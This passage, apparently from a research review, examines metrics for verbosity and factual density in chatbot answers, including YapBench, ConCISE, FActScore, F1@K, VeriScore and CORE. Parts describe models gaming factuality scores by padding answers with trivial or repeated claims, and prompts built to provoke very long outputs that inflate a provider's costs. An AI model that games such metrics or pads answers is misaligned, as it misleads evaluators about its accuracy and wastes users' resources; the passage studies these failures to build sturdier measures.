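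The benchmark doesn't check whether answers are correct. For "Who wrote 1984?", "Aldous Huxley" has 13 characters, the same as "George Orwell", so a model that named the wrong author would get a perfect score of zero, as would one that returned nothing. Borisov and colleagues left the check out because almost any model can answer these questions. That is a fair reason for questions this easy, but it wouldn't apply to harder ones, where models might be brief and wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, has the best index, so a low score is not a sign of general ability.

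Every prompt in YapBench calls for a brief answer, so a model that answered everything in one line would score very well but make a very poor tutor. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts that need detailed answers as a control, so that the benchmark does not reward brevity for its own sake.

A median also doesn't capture rare extremes. A model that is brief on most prompts but occasionally rambles for pages will have a good median, even though the long answers annoy some users and add to the token cost. Borisov and colleagues recommend looking at high percentiles too. Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) study such extremes in *BenchOverflow*. They wrote nine kinds of ordinary-looking prompt that tend to produce very long answers, gave them to nine models with a limit of 5,000 new tokens, and measured how often the output reached 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens.

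The researchers' main worry is cost, since anyone could run up a company's bill with such prompts, without the strange strings of characters that many attacks on models use. Adding a fixed reminder to be concise made very long outputs less common for several of the nine kinds of prompt. The rates of very long outputs are simple to calculate because nobody has to write a minimal answer, but they measure length alone, and a complete employee handbook might need all 5,000 tokens.

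### How far an answer can shrink

Writing a minimal answer by hand is practical for 304 easy prompts but not for the millions of questions a working chatbot receives. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) starts from the chatbot's own answer instead. It defines an answer as concise if removing any word would harm its meaning or accuracy.

A helper model tries to shorten the answer in three ways. It paraphrases the main ideas, it picks out the most relevant sentences word for word, and it strikes out every word that isn't essential. A second prompt then asks a model whether each version keeps the core meaning and every name, date and place. The score is the average length of the three versions as a share of the original:

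ConCISE = (paraphrase + extract + pruned text) / (3 × original)

with all lengths in words. (Ghafari and colleagues define the terms in their formula as differences in length, which would give padded answers the higher scores. The version above fits their results, in which higher scores go with answers that people found more concise.)

The padded paragraph about nitrogen at the start of this report uses 45 words to state one fact. A paraphrase could be "Earth's atmosphere is mostly nitrogen", at 5 words. The best single sentence to extract has 12 words, and pruning that sentence leaves "most of the Earth's atmosphere is nitrogen", at 7. The average is 8 words, so the score is 8/45, or 0.18. The other 45-word paragraph, which includes percentages and the triple bond, is much harder to shorten. A paraphrase might take 25 words and a pruned version 29, while an extract that kept every fact would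 need all 45. The average is 33 words, so the score is 33/45, or 0.73.

Ghafari and colleagues tested the measure on a dataset of questions drawn from 50 Wikipedia pages. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add filler and repetition but no new facts, and asked three people to rate how concise the answers were. The table shows how closely each method's scores followed the human ratings, and how often the method agreed with people about which of two answers was more concise.

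| Method | Rank correlation with human ratings | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ConCISE with GPT-4o | 0.63 | 90% |
| ConCISE with Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.54 | 94% |
| ConCISE with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 94% |
| ConCISE with Mistral Large 2 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Asking an LLM directly | −0.11 | 39% |

Asking an LLM to score an answer out of ten, or to pick the more concise of two, did not work here. The 39 per cent is below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, though the dataset is small enough that the gap could be due to chance. Having an LLM shorten the answer and then measuring the result worked much better.

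The 94 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-4o had instructions to make the padded answers notably longer. Choosing the shorter answer might have agreed with people just as often. Ghafari and colleagues don't report that comparison, so it's unclear how much the three compressions improve on a word count. The correlation also varies with the helper model, from 0.47 with Mistral's model to 0.63 with GPT-4o. If a company changed its helper model, its conciseness scores could change even if its chatbot's answers stayed the same.

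The definition also has a problem. Ghafari and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia point out that a legally required disclosure in a financial answer can look redundant while being essential. A helper might remove it and lower the score of an answer that could not legally have been shorter.

### What the extra text consists of

A single number for surplus length doesn't distinguish a useful aside from nonsense. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, looked at what the surplus contained. They were concerned about energy use, which rises as a model writes more. They gave 12 models 1,024 questions from each of five datasets, most of them factual, and compared the models' answers with the datasets' reference answers.

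Nearly all the answers were too long by that standard. On questions about tweets, the reference answers averaged 4 tokens, while GPT-4o mini averaged 23 and Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged 1,672. Generation was capped at 2,000 tokens, so Phi-3 mini's average suggests that it often failed to stop, which is a different problem from explaining too much.

Poddar and colleagues read 300 answers to draw up six categories of text. Two of the researchers then marked which parts of 500 more answers belonged to which category.

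| Category | Example | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | "Paris", when the question is the capital of France | 42% |
| Additional helpful information | Paris is a centre of art and culture | 21% |
| Irrelevant text | A remark about American recipes, when the question is who discovered America | 18% |
| Reasoning or explanation | The steps for adding 2 and 2 | 11.5% |
| Conversational remarks | "I hope that helps!" | 5.2% |
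| Redundant information | A closing summary of the same answer | About 2% |

The figure for redundant text is what remains after subtracting the other five. On average, a bare answer took up 42 per cent of the text. About a third of the text was extra information or explanation, which some users want, so not all of the other 58 per cent was waste. Only about a quarter of the text was irrelevant, conversational or redundant. Poddar and colleagues compare the extras to business class, which is pleasant but not needed to reach the destination. They would still rather have models give minimal answers by default and let users ask for more.

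The shares would probably differ for late-2026 models. Much of the irrelevant text came from the Phi-3 models and from Llama 3.1, which often kept writing after answering. The newer models in the study tended to add more information and explanation than the older ones. If that trend has continued, the excess text in today's responses includes less irrelevant text and more that a reader could plausibly want, so it is harder to say how much to cut.

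Sorting text this way also requires human annotators. Both annotators labelled the first 50 answers, and their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about redundant text, especially where it was mixed with the answer and the extra information, so the 2 per cent is the least reliable figure in the table. When Poddar and colleagues had GPT-4o label the text using a detailed description of the categories, its agreement with the human labels was only 0.39. A current model may well do better, but it would need the same check before anyone relied on it.

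Poddar and colleagues also tried telling the model to "Only provide the minimal answer", which shortened answers by about 60 per cent on average and reduced energy use by 28 per cent. In about 19 per cent of cases the minimal answer didn't come first, usually because the model had opened with pleasantries, so simply cutting off the end of each answer would work much less well.

After this instruction, answers also matched the wording of the reference answers more closely, which Poddar and colleagues count as an improvement in quality. But the references were short, so removing anything they didn't contain would improve the match, even if a user would have valued it. When asked to leave out conversational remarks, Gemma 2 9B sometimes dropped explanations and useful context too.

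### The same answers under three methods

The methods give conflicting results even in very simple cases. The next table scores four answers to the question about which gas makes up most of the atmosphere. The TREC scores assume that nitrogen is the assessor's only vital nugget. The ConCISE scores use the compressions above and assume that a one-word answer can't be shortened.

| Answer | TREC score (F) | YapBench excess (characters) | ConCISE |
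|---|---|---|---|
| "Nitrogen." | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Oxygen." | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Padded paragraph | 0.90 | 241 | 0.18 |
| Informative paragraph | 0.90 to 1.00 | 241 | 0.73 |

Only the TREC score separates the right one-word answer from the wrong one, because only it checks content against a list. Its penalty for length is mild. The padded paragraph still scores 0.90 with 206 characters, not counting spaces, where 100 were allowed. The informative paragraph also scores 0.90 if the assessor lists only nitrogen, but 1.00 if the list includes the facts about oxygen, argon and the triple bond as acceptable extras. Two reasonable assessors could therefore disagree about whether the informative paragraph has any surplus text.

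YapBench's minimal answers involve the same subjectivity, but it fixes them in advance and applies them identically to every model. It can't distinguish the two paragraphs, since all 241 extra characters count equally. ConCISE does distinguish them, but it gives a fairly high score to a paragraph of facts that a quiz player never asked for, because it measures how tightly an answer is written, not how much of it the question called for. That gap is serious if the shares that Poddar and colleagues found are typical. They found that repetition, the fault that compression detects best, made up the smallest part of the text, and that unrequested information was ten times as common.

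A sensible rule would be to measure surplus only in answers that pass a content check, so that "Oxygen" and a blank page earn no credit for being short. YapBench could easily add this check for questions with one short answer. For open-ended questions, someone has to list the answer's claims and decide which are true and relevant. NIST's assessors found the listing alone unworkable by hand, and researchers now use language models for the job.

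## Extracting, checking and counting claims

A short example shows how language models extract and check claims. Suppose a chatbot writes:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. No scientist has a more inspiring story. Curie, a native of Warsaw, lies in the Panthéon in Paris.

A program splits the paragraph into four sentences. The decomposer, the model that turns text into claims, extracts seven claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, "She won the Nobel Prize in Physics" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics", because "Curie" could also mean her husband Pierre, who won the same prize. The system then drops opinions and duplicates and checks the remaining claims against a source such as Wikipedia or web search results.

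| Claim after rewriting | Result |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910 | Not supported (it was 1911) |
| No scientist has a more inspiring story than Marie Curie | Dropped as an opinion |
| Marie Curie was a native of Warsaw | Dropped as a duplicate |
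| Marie Curie lies in the Panthéon in Paris | Supported |

Five claims remain, and the sources support four of them, or 80 per cent. Real systems often skip some of these steps, which changes the result. For example, keeping the duplicate would have made the score five out of six, or 83 per cent.

### The share of supported claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used this approach to measure the accuracy of biographies written by chatbots. Their score is

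FActScore = average over answers of (supported claims / all claims)

with Wikipedia as the source. Requests that the model declines don't count. In the original study, people corrected a list of claims that an early OpenAI model had extracted, and others checked each claim. Where two people checked the same biography, they agreed 88 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on which model had written it. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58 per cent.

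Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. They report an error of less than two points, but no single version of their checker achieved this for all three models they tested. The version that came closest for InstructGPT and ChatGPT scored PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, 10 points too low. A checker can get the average right while making many mistakes if it wrongly accepts about as many claims as it wrongly rejects. When used as the checker, ChatGPT classified individual claims more accurately, but its overall scores were often further off because most of its mistakes were in the same direction.

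The choice of models in the pipeline also affects the score. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the system with open models, and GPT-4's score for the same biographies fell from 73 to 50 per cent. The ranking of the ten models tested did not change. A FActScore is therefore a reasonable way to rank models under one setup, but a poor estimate of how much of a model's writing is true.

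The score also doesn't measure how much an answer says. In the automated comparison, GPT-4 scored 73 per cent and ChatGPT 72, although GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT only 37. Accuracy fell towards the end of the biographies, so a model could raise its score by stopping early. According to PyPI's *FActScore* page, the software lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten claims, or about two sentences, unless the user turns the penalty off. This penalty affects very short answers but does not distinguish 37 claims from 61. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals next to the score.

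### Adding credit for more claims

LongFact, a 2024 set of questions on 38 topics, uses a score that also gives credit for the number of supported claims. Its automatic checker, SAFE, extracts claims using FActScore's instructions, rewrites vague claims and drops those it classifies as irrelevant, according to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024). SAFE then searches Google for evidence.

The score, F1@K, combines precision with recall:

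precision P = S / N

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

S is the number of supported claims, and N is the total number of claims. If S is zero, the score is zero. K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that K is used because it is usually impossible to list every claim an ideal answer should contain.

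Here are the scores of two answers at K = 64:

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 32 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| B | 60 of 75 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

B makes 15 unsupported claims and A only two, but B wins easily because it has twice as many supported ones. As long as an answer has no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (N + K)

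which gives 60/96 for A and 120/139 for B. Adding a claim always increases the denominator by 1, and it increases the numerator by 2 if the claim is supported. On average, the addition raises the score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For A, that threshold is 31 per cent. A would therefore gain, on average, from an extra claim that was twice as likely to be wrong as right. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise any further and a guess like that would lower the score.

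The ranking depends on K. At K = 32, A scores 0.94 and B 0.89, so A is the better answer for someone who wants about 30 facts. Real scores also vary widely with K. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of false statements by language models, lists LongFact scores for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, at 92.8 per cent, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64, so its answers must often have contained far fewer than 64 supported claims.

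The F1@K formula does not include the number of words. If A took 300 words and B took 1,500, their scores would be the same, and B could add another thousand words of pleasantries without lowering its score. F1@K rewards longer answers if they contain more supported claims, but it does not measure density.

### Counting only what can be checked

Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted claims that nobody needs to check, such as "3.2 is a number". It also turned one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, including that the house is a place and that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. It extracted opinions and personal anecdotes too. Any of these can raise or lower a score while revealing little about accuracy.

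VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail to identify it. This excludes advice, fiction and opinion. It extracts claims one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before and one after as context so that it can replace pronouns. In a test on GPT-4's answers, it found 2.31 claims per sentence when the model continued passages from non-fiction books and 0.03 when it wrote stories.

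VeriScore uses F1@K but sets K separately for each kind of question, as the median number of claims in the answers of all the models being compared. This avoids requiring 64 facts when a good answer needs only ten. But the same answer can get a different score when it is compared with different models. Answer A scores 0.83 if the median is 40 claims and 0.63 if it is 64, so its score would fall if the other models wrote longer answers with more claims.

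To test the extraction, Song and colleagues showed three annotators pairs of claim lists and asked which list had more verifiable and less unverifiable content. The annotators preferred VeriScore's list to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. The question suited VeriScore, which was designed to avoid unverifiable content.

The annotators also checked claims against search results. All three gave the same verdict on 82 per cent of the 50 claims they had in common. Across 320 claims, the search results supported 55 per cent, contradicted 3 per cent and were inconclusive for the other 42 per cent. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so most unsupported claims have not been shown to be false. A true but obscure claim can therefore lower an answer's score.

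Researchers still use the method. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which trains models to leave out claims they are unsure of, uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure.

### More accurate extraction

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, a Microsoft method that handles ambiguity more carefully. It first decides whether a sentence contains anything checkable and removes any parts that can't be checked. It then looks for ambiguous phrases. For example, a sentence might say that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at companies A and B, without making clear whether both companies did both. If the surrounding text makes the meaning clear, Claimify rewrites the sentence. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. It then extracts claims from the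 sentences that remain.

One test compared Claimify with three other claim-extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for all of them. One of the three, DnD, splits and rewrites sentences in a single step. The test broke each sentence into small pieces of information and labelled each piece as checkable or not. A method handled a piece correctly if it captured checkable information or left out uncheckable information.

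| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable pieces captured | All pieces handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 76.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 74.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 64.7% |

The claims VeriScore extracted were almost always faithful to the text, but it missed 44 per cent of the checkable information. The annotators who preferred its tidy lists to SAFE's may therefore have been looking at lists that left out a lot. These omissions are a serious problem for measuring how much an answer says, but they matter less for estimating what share of its claims is true, provided the missing claims are about as accurate as the rest.

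GPT-4o also did most of the grading, although Metropolitansky and Larson checked samples by hand and agreed with 97 per cent of its decisions about what the claims covered. They were testing their own method and used only one set of answers.

Metropolitansky and Larson also tested whether missing context changed the verdict on a claim. They compared the verdict on each extracted claim with the verdict on a version that included all the missing context. Suppose a podcast about electric cars mentions John Smith's support for government regulations, and a decomposer extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might find that he opposes regulation of AI and wrongly judge the claim false. With Google as the search engine, the result was satisfactory for 80.6 per cent of Claimify's claims and about 78 per cent of those from the other three methods, so context remains a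 weakness of all four.

### More accurate checking

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems on answers in which people had labelled 6,954 claims. The paper's own system is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to do the whole job. It groups claims about the same person or thing, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses what it finds for related claims. The other systems include FIRE, which keeps searching until it can decide on a claim, and *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of VeriScore that extracts and checks claims together.

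In the table, verdict accuracy is the average of two F1 scores, one for supported claims and one for unsupported claims. The last column shows how well each system's list of claims matched the human list.

| System | Verdict accuracy | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted | Match with human claim list (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAVer | 74.1 | 36% | 74.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 72.2 | 42% | 65.3 |
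| GPT-4.1, no search | 70.7 | 61% | 72.1 |
| FIRE | 69.3 | 48% | 32.0 |
| VeriFastScore | 65.0 | 36% | 46.1 |
| FActScore | 64.6 | 47% | 31.0 |
| SAFE | 62.1 | 66% | 56.8 |
| VeriScore | 60.9 | 50% | 46.6 |

Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. At that rate, about five of answer B's 15 unsupported claims would count as supported. GPT-4.1 did better from memory than the older pipelines did with a search engine, although it accepted far too many unsupported claims. But FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all beat GPT-4.1 on the comparison's other benchmark, so these results don't show that searching is useless.

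Zheng and colleagues matched claims crudely, by the similarity of their wording, so a correct claim in different words could count as a miss. A system that divided the text more finely than the annotators also lost points in the last column. The verdict scores cover only matched claims, so they compare systems on partly different claims. The test includes none of the strongest models of late 2026, which may be more accurate.

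Another recent approach mostly avoids extracting claims. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks simple sentences whole and breaks down only those with a complicated structure. On 2,468 sentences that both methods covered, it and VeriScore were each 74 per cent accurate at separating supported from unsupported statements, with the two groups weighted equally. When the task also required distinguishing statements that the evidence refuted from those it merely failed to confirm, ElementCheck scored 57 per cent and VeriScore 52.

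Their experiments also suggest that accurate checking may depend more on searching for the right thing than on reading more pages. With a single search and ten results per sentence, a version running on GPT-4o-mini caught 16 per cent of the unsupported sentences. Doubling the number of results lowered this to 11 per cent, perhaps because the extra text was distracting. Running a new, more specific search on the uncertain parts raised it to 52 per cent. But a method that checks whole sentences doesn't count claims, so it can't replace the decomposer in a measure of density.

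### Trivial and repeated claims

If a score depends only on precision, the easiest way to raise it is to say things that are obviously true. The paragraph about Marie Curie had four supported claims out of five. Adding 15 statements such as "Marie Curie was a person" and "Marie Curie existed" would raise its precision from 80 to 95 per cent without teaching the reader anything more. Repeating "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" in 15 different ways would have the same effect if the system didn't remove duplicates.

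Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that models can learn to write biographies full of trivial or repeated facts. They trained a small Mistral model and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, to do this, then scored the biographies with FActScore before and after adding their own filter.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
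| Mistral, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 appeared far more accurate than an ordinary Mistral model with much more factual knowledge. SAFE's precision scores were almost as easy to inflate.

The filter, called CORE, sits between extraction and checking. It starts from a list of statements that are true of nearly anyone, such as "this person breathes", and gives each claim the weight

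w = −log P(claim, given the obvious statements)

A claim that is 99 per cent likely to be true of any person has a weight of 0.01, while one that is 5 per cent likely has a weight of 3.0. CORE then chooses the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim follows from another. The set can't contain both "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969", so CORE keeps the second, which is more informative. Only the claims in the chosen set go to the checker.

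The filter can lower the scores of honest answers. On medical questions, ordinary Mistral answers fell from 83 to 71 per cent, probably because the filter removed easy claims that were true. It also relies on another model to estimate the probabilities and decide which claims follow from others. A surprising claim isn't necessarily useful, although Jiang and colleagues offer an extra check for relevance.

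F1@K stops a model from scoring well with three safe claims, but a model could still earn a perfect score at K = 64 with 64 different trivial ones. *VERISCORE*'s stricter definition of a claim makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, since many trivial facts are verifiable.

The risk is greater when developers train a model on such a score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore uses a reward with three parts:

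reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims, T is the number of all claims, and λ and μ set the weights of the second and third parts. The first part is essentially precision. The second rewards detail with diminishing returns, so going from 10 supported claims to 20 adds about four times as much as going from 60 to 70. The third uses an LLM judge to compare the answer's general quality and relevance with those of a reference answer, which should lower the score of an answer that is just a string of trivial facts. But the judge could also reintroduce verbosity bias into a score meant to depend on facts.

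Another option is to decide in advance which facts matter, much as NIST's assessors did with their vital nuggets. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) scores an answer against a list of checks, grouped by importance. Within each group,

score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

where the answer meets M checks, partly meets P, misses S and contradicts C. An answer that meets six checks, partly meets two, misses one and contradicts one scores 5/11, or 0.45. If it had left out the false statement, it would have scored 7/10, or 0.70, so a wrong guess costs much more than an omission. Fixed weights for the groups prevent a large number of minor checks from outweighing the few essential ones. A trivial statement earns nothing unless it is on the list, and repeating a fact doesn't meet the same check twice.

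The drawback is that someone has to write a good list for every question. *Precise Information Control* deals with a case where the user supplies the list of claims and wants an answer that includes all of them and no others. Recall can then be defined as the share of supplied claims that the answer includes, and repeating a claim doesn't raise it. Most questions to a chatbot don't come with such a list.

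## Whether claims per token can be measured reliably

F1@K does not account for how many words an answer uses, and the obvious remedy is to divide the number of claims by the length in tokens. Suppose answer A from the F1@K example, with 30 supported claims out of 32, is 300 tokens long, and answer B, with 60 out of 75, is 900 tokens long. A makes 0.10 supported claims per token and B makes 0.067. B had the higher F1 score at K = 64, 0.86 to 0.63, but it scores lower here because it has twice as many supported claims in three times as much text.

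The ratio is only useful, though, if two people who measure the same answers get roughly the same result.

### Which claims to count

| Claims counted | A | B | A per token | B per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32 | 75 | 0.107 | 0.083 |
| Supported | 30 | 60 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| Supported and relevant | 27 | 45 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| Supported, important ones counted four times | 36 | 120 | 0.120 | 0.133 |

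The last two rows use invented figures. They assume that 27 of A's supported claims and 45 of B's are relevant to the question, and that two of A's and 20 of B's are important. With those weights, B is ahead again.

Counting only supported claims, rather than all claims, avoids giving false statements full credit, but it makes the ratio depend on the evidence used to check them. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scored biographies with VeriScore, which checks claims using web search, and then rechecked the claims against each person's Wikipedia article. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. At that rate, B's density would fall from 0.067 to 0.027 without any change to its text.

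Relevance is even harder to judge. When Amatya and colleagues used an LLM to filter out irrelevant claims, it removed 12 per cent of an untrained baseline model's supported claims on biographies and 20 per cent on a more varied set of factual requests. Measured against labels that two human annotators agreed on, the LLM was correct on 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed, so the filtered count is too low. Weighting claims also requires judgement. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, weights claims by risk, and an expert in another field would need a different scale.

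A published version of the ratio turns it upside down. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, asked models 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, each with a list of facts that a good answer must contain. Their measure is

tokens per correct fact = average over answers of (tokens in the answer / listed facts it conveys)

When density is measured in tokens per correct fact, lower is better. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, used 367 tokens per correct fact when it answered a standalone question and 544 when the same question came at the end of a conversation. Supplying it with retrieved documents cut the first figure to 194. At 367 tokens per fact, the model produced roughly 0.003 facts per token, less than a thirtieth of A's density. Much of that gap comes from counting only the facts on a short list, so densities from different studies are comparable only if the studies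 count the same thing.

Tokens per fact cannot be calculated for an answer that conveys none of the listed facts, because the divisor is zero. Chen and colleagues assign such an answer the highest tokens-per-fact value among the model's other answers. A weak model fairly often conveys none of the facts, so the value from one very wordy answer can be counted many times in its average.

When claims are divided by tokens, an answer without claims scores zero, but very short answers can distort the average. If "Nitrogen." is two tokens long, its one claim gives it a score of 0.5. Averaging that with answer A's 0.10 gives 0.30, although the two answers together make 31 claims in 302 tokens, or 0.103 claims per token. Dividing total claims by total tokens avoids this distortion but gives long answers more weight.

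### How finely to split a sentence

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, split 500 biographies from each of 12 models into claims using seven methods. The average biography contained 20.2 claims by the coarsest method and 43.5 by the finest. Switching from the coarsest method to the finest would therefore more than double the measured claims per token.

Most of the methods gave a language model a few worked examples and asked it to list the facts in a sentence. The coarsest method came from WiCE, a project on checking Wikipedia claims. The most fine-grained used examples based on Bertrand Russell's theory of logical atomism, so that each claim gave one property of one thing or one relation between two things. The examples seemed to matter more than the instruction, since two methods with the same examples but differently worded instructions produced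 32.9 and 32.6 claims.

Splitting text into claims has no natural stopping point. One test sentence said that Alfred Hitchcock's films continue to captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers. That could make four claims, one for each pairing of verb and object, but no method listed all four. Only the finest-grained method separated "suspenseful" from "thrilling". None divided the date of Hitchcock's death into day, month and year, although each could count as a single fact.

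Two decomposers can both make few mistakes and still differ by a factor of two in how many claims they find, so checking the claims for mistakes doesn't establish that the count is reliable. Wanner and colleagues found that the original sentence supported 98 per cent of the claims from the coarsest method and 96 per cent of those from the finest. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that of 410 hand-checked claims from its own decomposer, one misstated the answer and 13 made no sense without context.

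The disagreement would be harmless if one decomposer always counted, say, half as many claims as another. Wanner and colleagues found something fairly close to that. GPT-4's biographies had the most claims under all seven methods, and the other models changed order only where their counts were close.

However, models differ much more in how many claims they make than in how densely they make them. In the biographies that people split up for Min and colleagues, the counts looked like this:

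| Model | Facts per biography | Words | Facts per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 110.6 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 154.5 | 0.22 |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 151.0 | 0.27 |

PerplexityAI made 55 per cent more claims than InstructGPT, but the highest density was only 20 per cent above the lowest. ChatGPT ranks second by number of claims and last by density. A distortion of 10 per cent could easily change the ranking by density, but would not change the ranking by number of claims.

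The method used to split a text into claims can change which model appears to make more of them. In the data of Wanner and colleagues, FActScore's decomposer found 4 per cent more claims in biographies by Vicuna 13B, an open model, than in those by the smaller Vicuna 7B, while WiCE's found 9 per cent fewer. Both decomposers processed the same texts, so switching between them changed the models' relative claim density by about 15 per cent. Most of the conflict came from claims that the decomposers had made up. Once the researchers removed claims that the original sentence did not support, all seven methods agreed that the larger model made fewer, by 7 to 12 per cent. This check takes little work, and anyone who counts claims should run it.

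It does not remove every conflict. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, ran three decomposers, all using GPT-4o-mini, on sentences from Wikipedia with an average length of 34 tokens and on ChatGPT answers with an average of 67. Dividing their average claim counts by those lengths gives these densities:

| Decomposer | Claims per Wikipedia text | Claims per ChatGPT answer | Wikipedia density | ChatGPT density |
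|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 2.63 | 5.05 | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| WiCE | 3.10 | 5.41 | 0.092 | 0.081 |
| FActScore | 3.91 | 8.69 | 0.116 | 0.130 |

Wikipedia text has more claims per token than ChatGPT text when measured with WiCE's decomposer, fewer with FActScore's, and about the same number with VeriScore's. The comparison is rough, because it uses averages and GPT-4o had rewritten the answers to make sense without the question. Still, multiplying one decomposer's densities by a constant does not give another's.

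Hu, Long and Wang found that FActScore's decomposer tends to split text too much, while VeriScore's tends to leave claims out. In their example, a chatbot says that the success of a Russian fighter jet will depend on a variety of factors, including its performance in combat. FActScore's decomposer extracted three claims from this and VeriScore's extracted none. A decomposer that splits too much can find many claims in such vague prose, which may explain why ChatGPT gained so much from the change. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) warns more generally that a fixed method of splitting may work poorly when texts vary in how densely they pack facts, as they do in any comparison of densities.

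Human counts are an imperfect standard, but they give some idea of the error. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators found different numbers of claims in 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT's number was higher in 48 of them. Chen and colleagues compared their decomposer with people on 100 answers and found an average gap of 18 per cent. If a decomposer undercounted A and overcounted B by that much, A would score 0.082 and B 0.079, and A's lead would fall from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent. Amatya and colleagues also had two people look at 300 claims that VeriScore had extracted, and both judged that 24 of them were not claims.

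How a text is split into claims matters less when researchers only want the share of claims that are true. *VetScore* found problems in 11 of 120 decompositions, but correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006. Splitting a true claim in two adds one to both the supported claims and the total, so the share hardly changes. The same split raises claims per token, because the number of claims increases while the length stays the same.

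### Running the same decomposer twice

Even a single decomposer doesn't always produce the same list of claims from the same text. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half of the answers got identical lists. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracted claims three times from the same piece of model reasoning and measured the share of all claims found by either of two runs that both runs found. This overlap averaged 0.89 for text by Kimi K2 Thinking and 0.79 for text by DeepSeek V3.2. The test was strict, since two claims matched only if their recorded content was identical.

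Human experts can be more consistent with each other than a model is with itself. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) extracted the legal issues from 50 court judgments. Two human annotators agreed with an F1 score of 88 per cent, while two runs of one model agreed at 78 per cent, even at zero temperature, a setting that is supposed to make output repeatable.

Claims per token uses only the number of claims in a list, so two lists with different claims can still give the same ratio. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) ran its full test of clinical answers three times, with new answers each time, and each model's total number of claims stayed within about 6 per cent. The number of claims per sentence varied even less. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 345, 330 and 334 claims in 792, 760 and 765 sentences, which is 0.44, 0.43 and 0.44 claims per sentence. A density measured over hundreds of claims can therefore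 be fairly repeatable even when the density of a single answer is not. But repetition averages out only random error, so it won't correct for a decomposer that always splits one model's style of writing too finely.

### Propositional density

In the 1970s, the psychologist Walter Kintsch and his colleagues analysed the ideas in texts as propositions, each made up of a predicate and the things it applies to. A text's propositional density, also called idea density, is the number of propositions divided by the number of words. "Cold rain fell heavily on the empty harbour" contains five propositions: the rain fell, it was cold, it fell heavily, it fell on the harbour, and the harbour was empty. The sentence has eight words, so its density is about 0.63.

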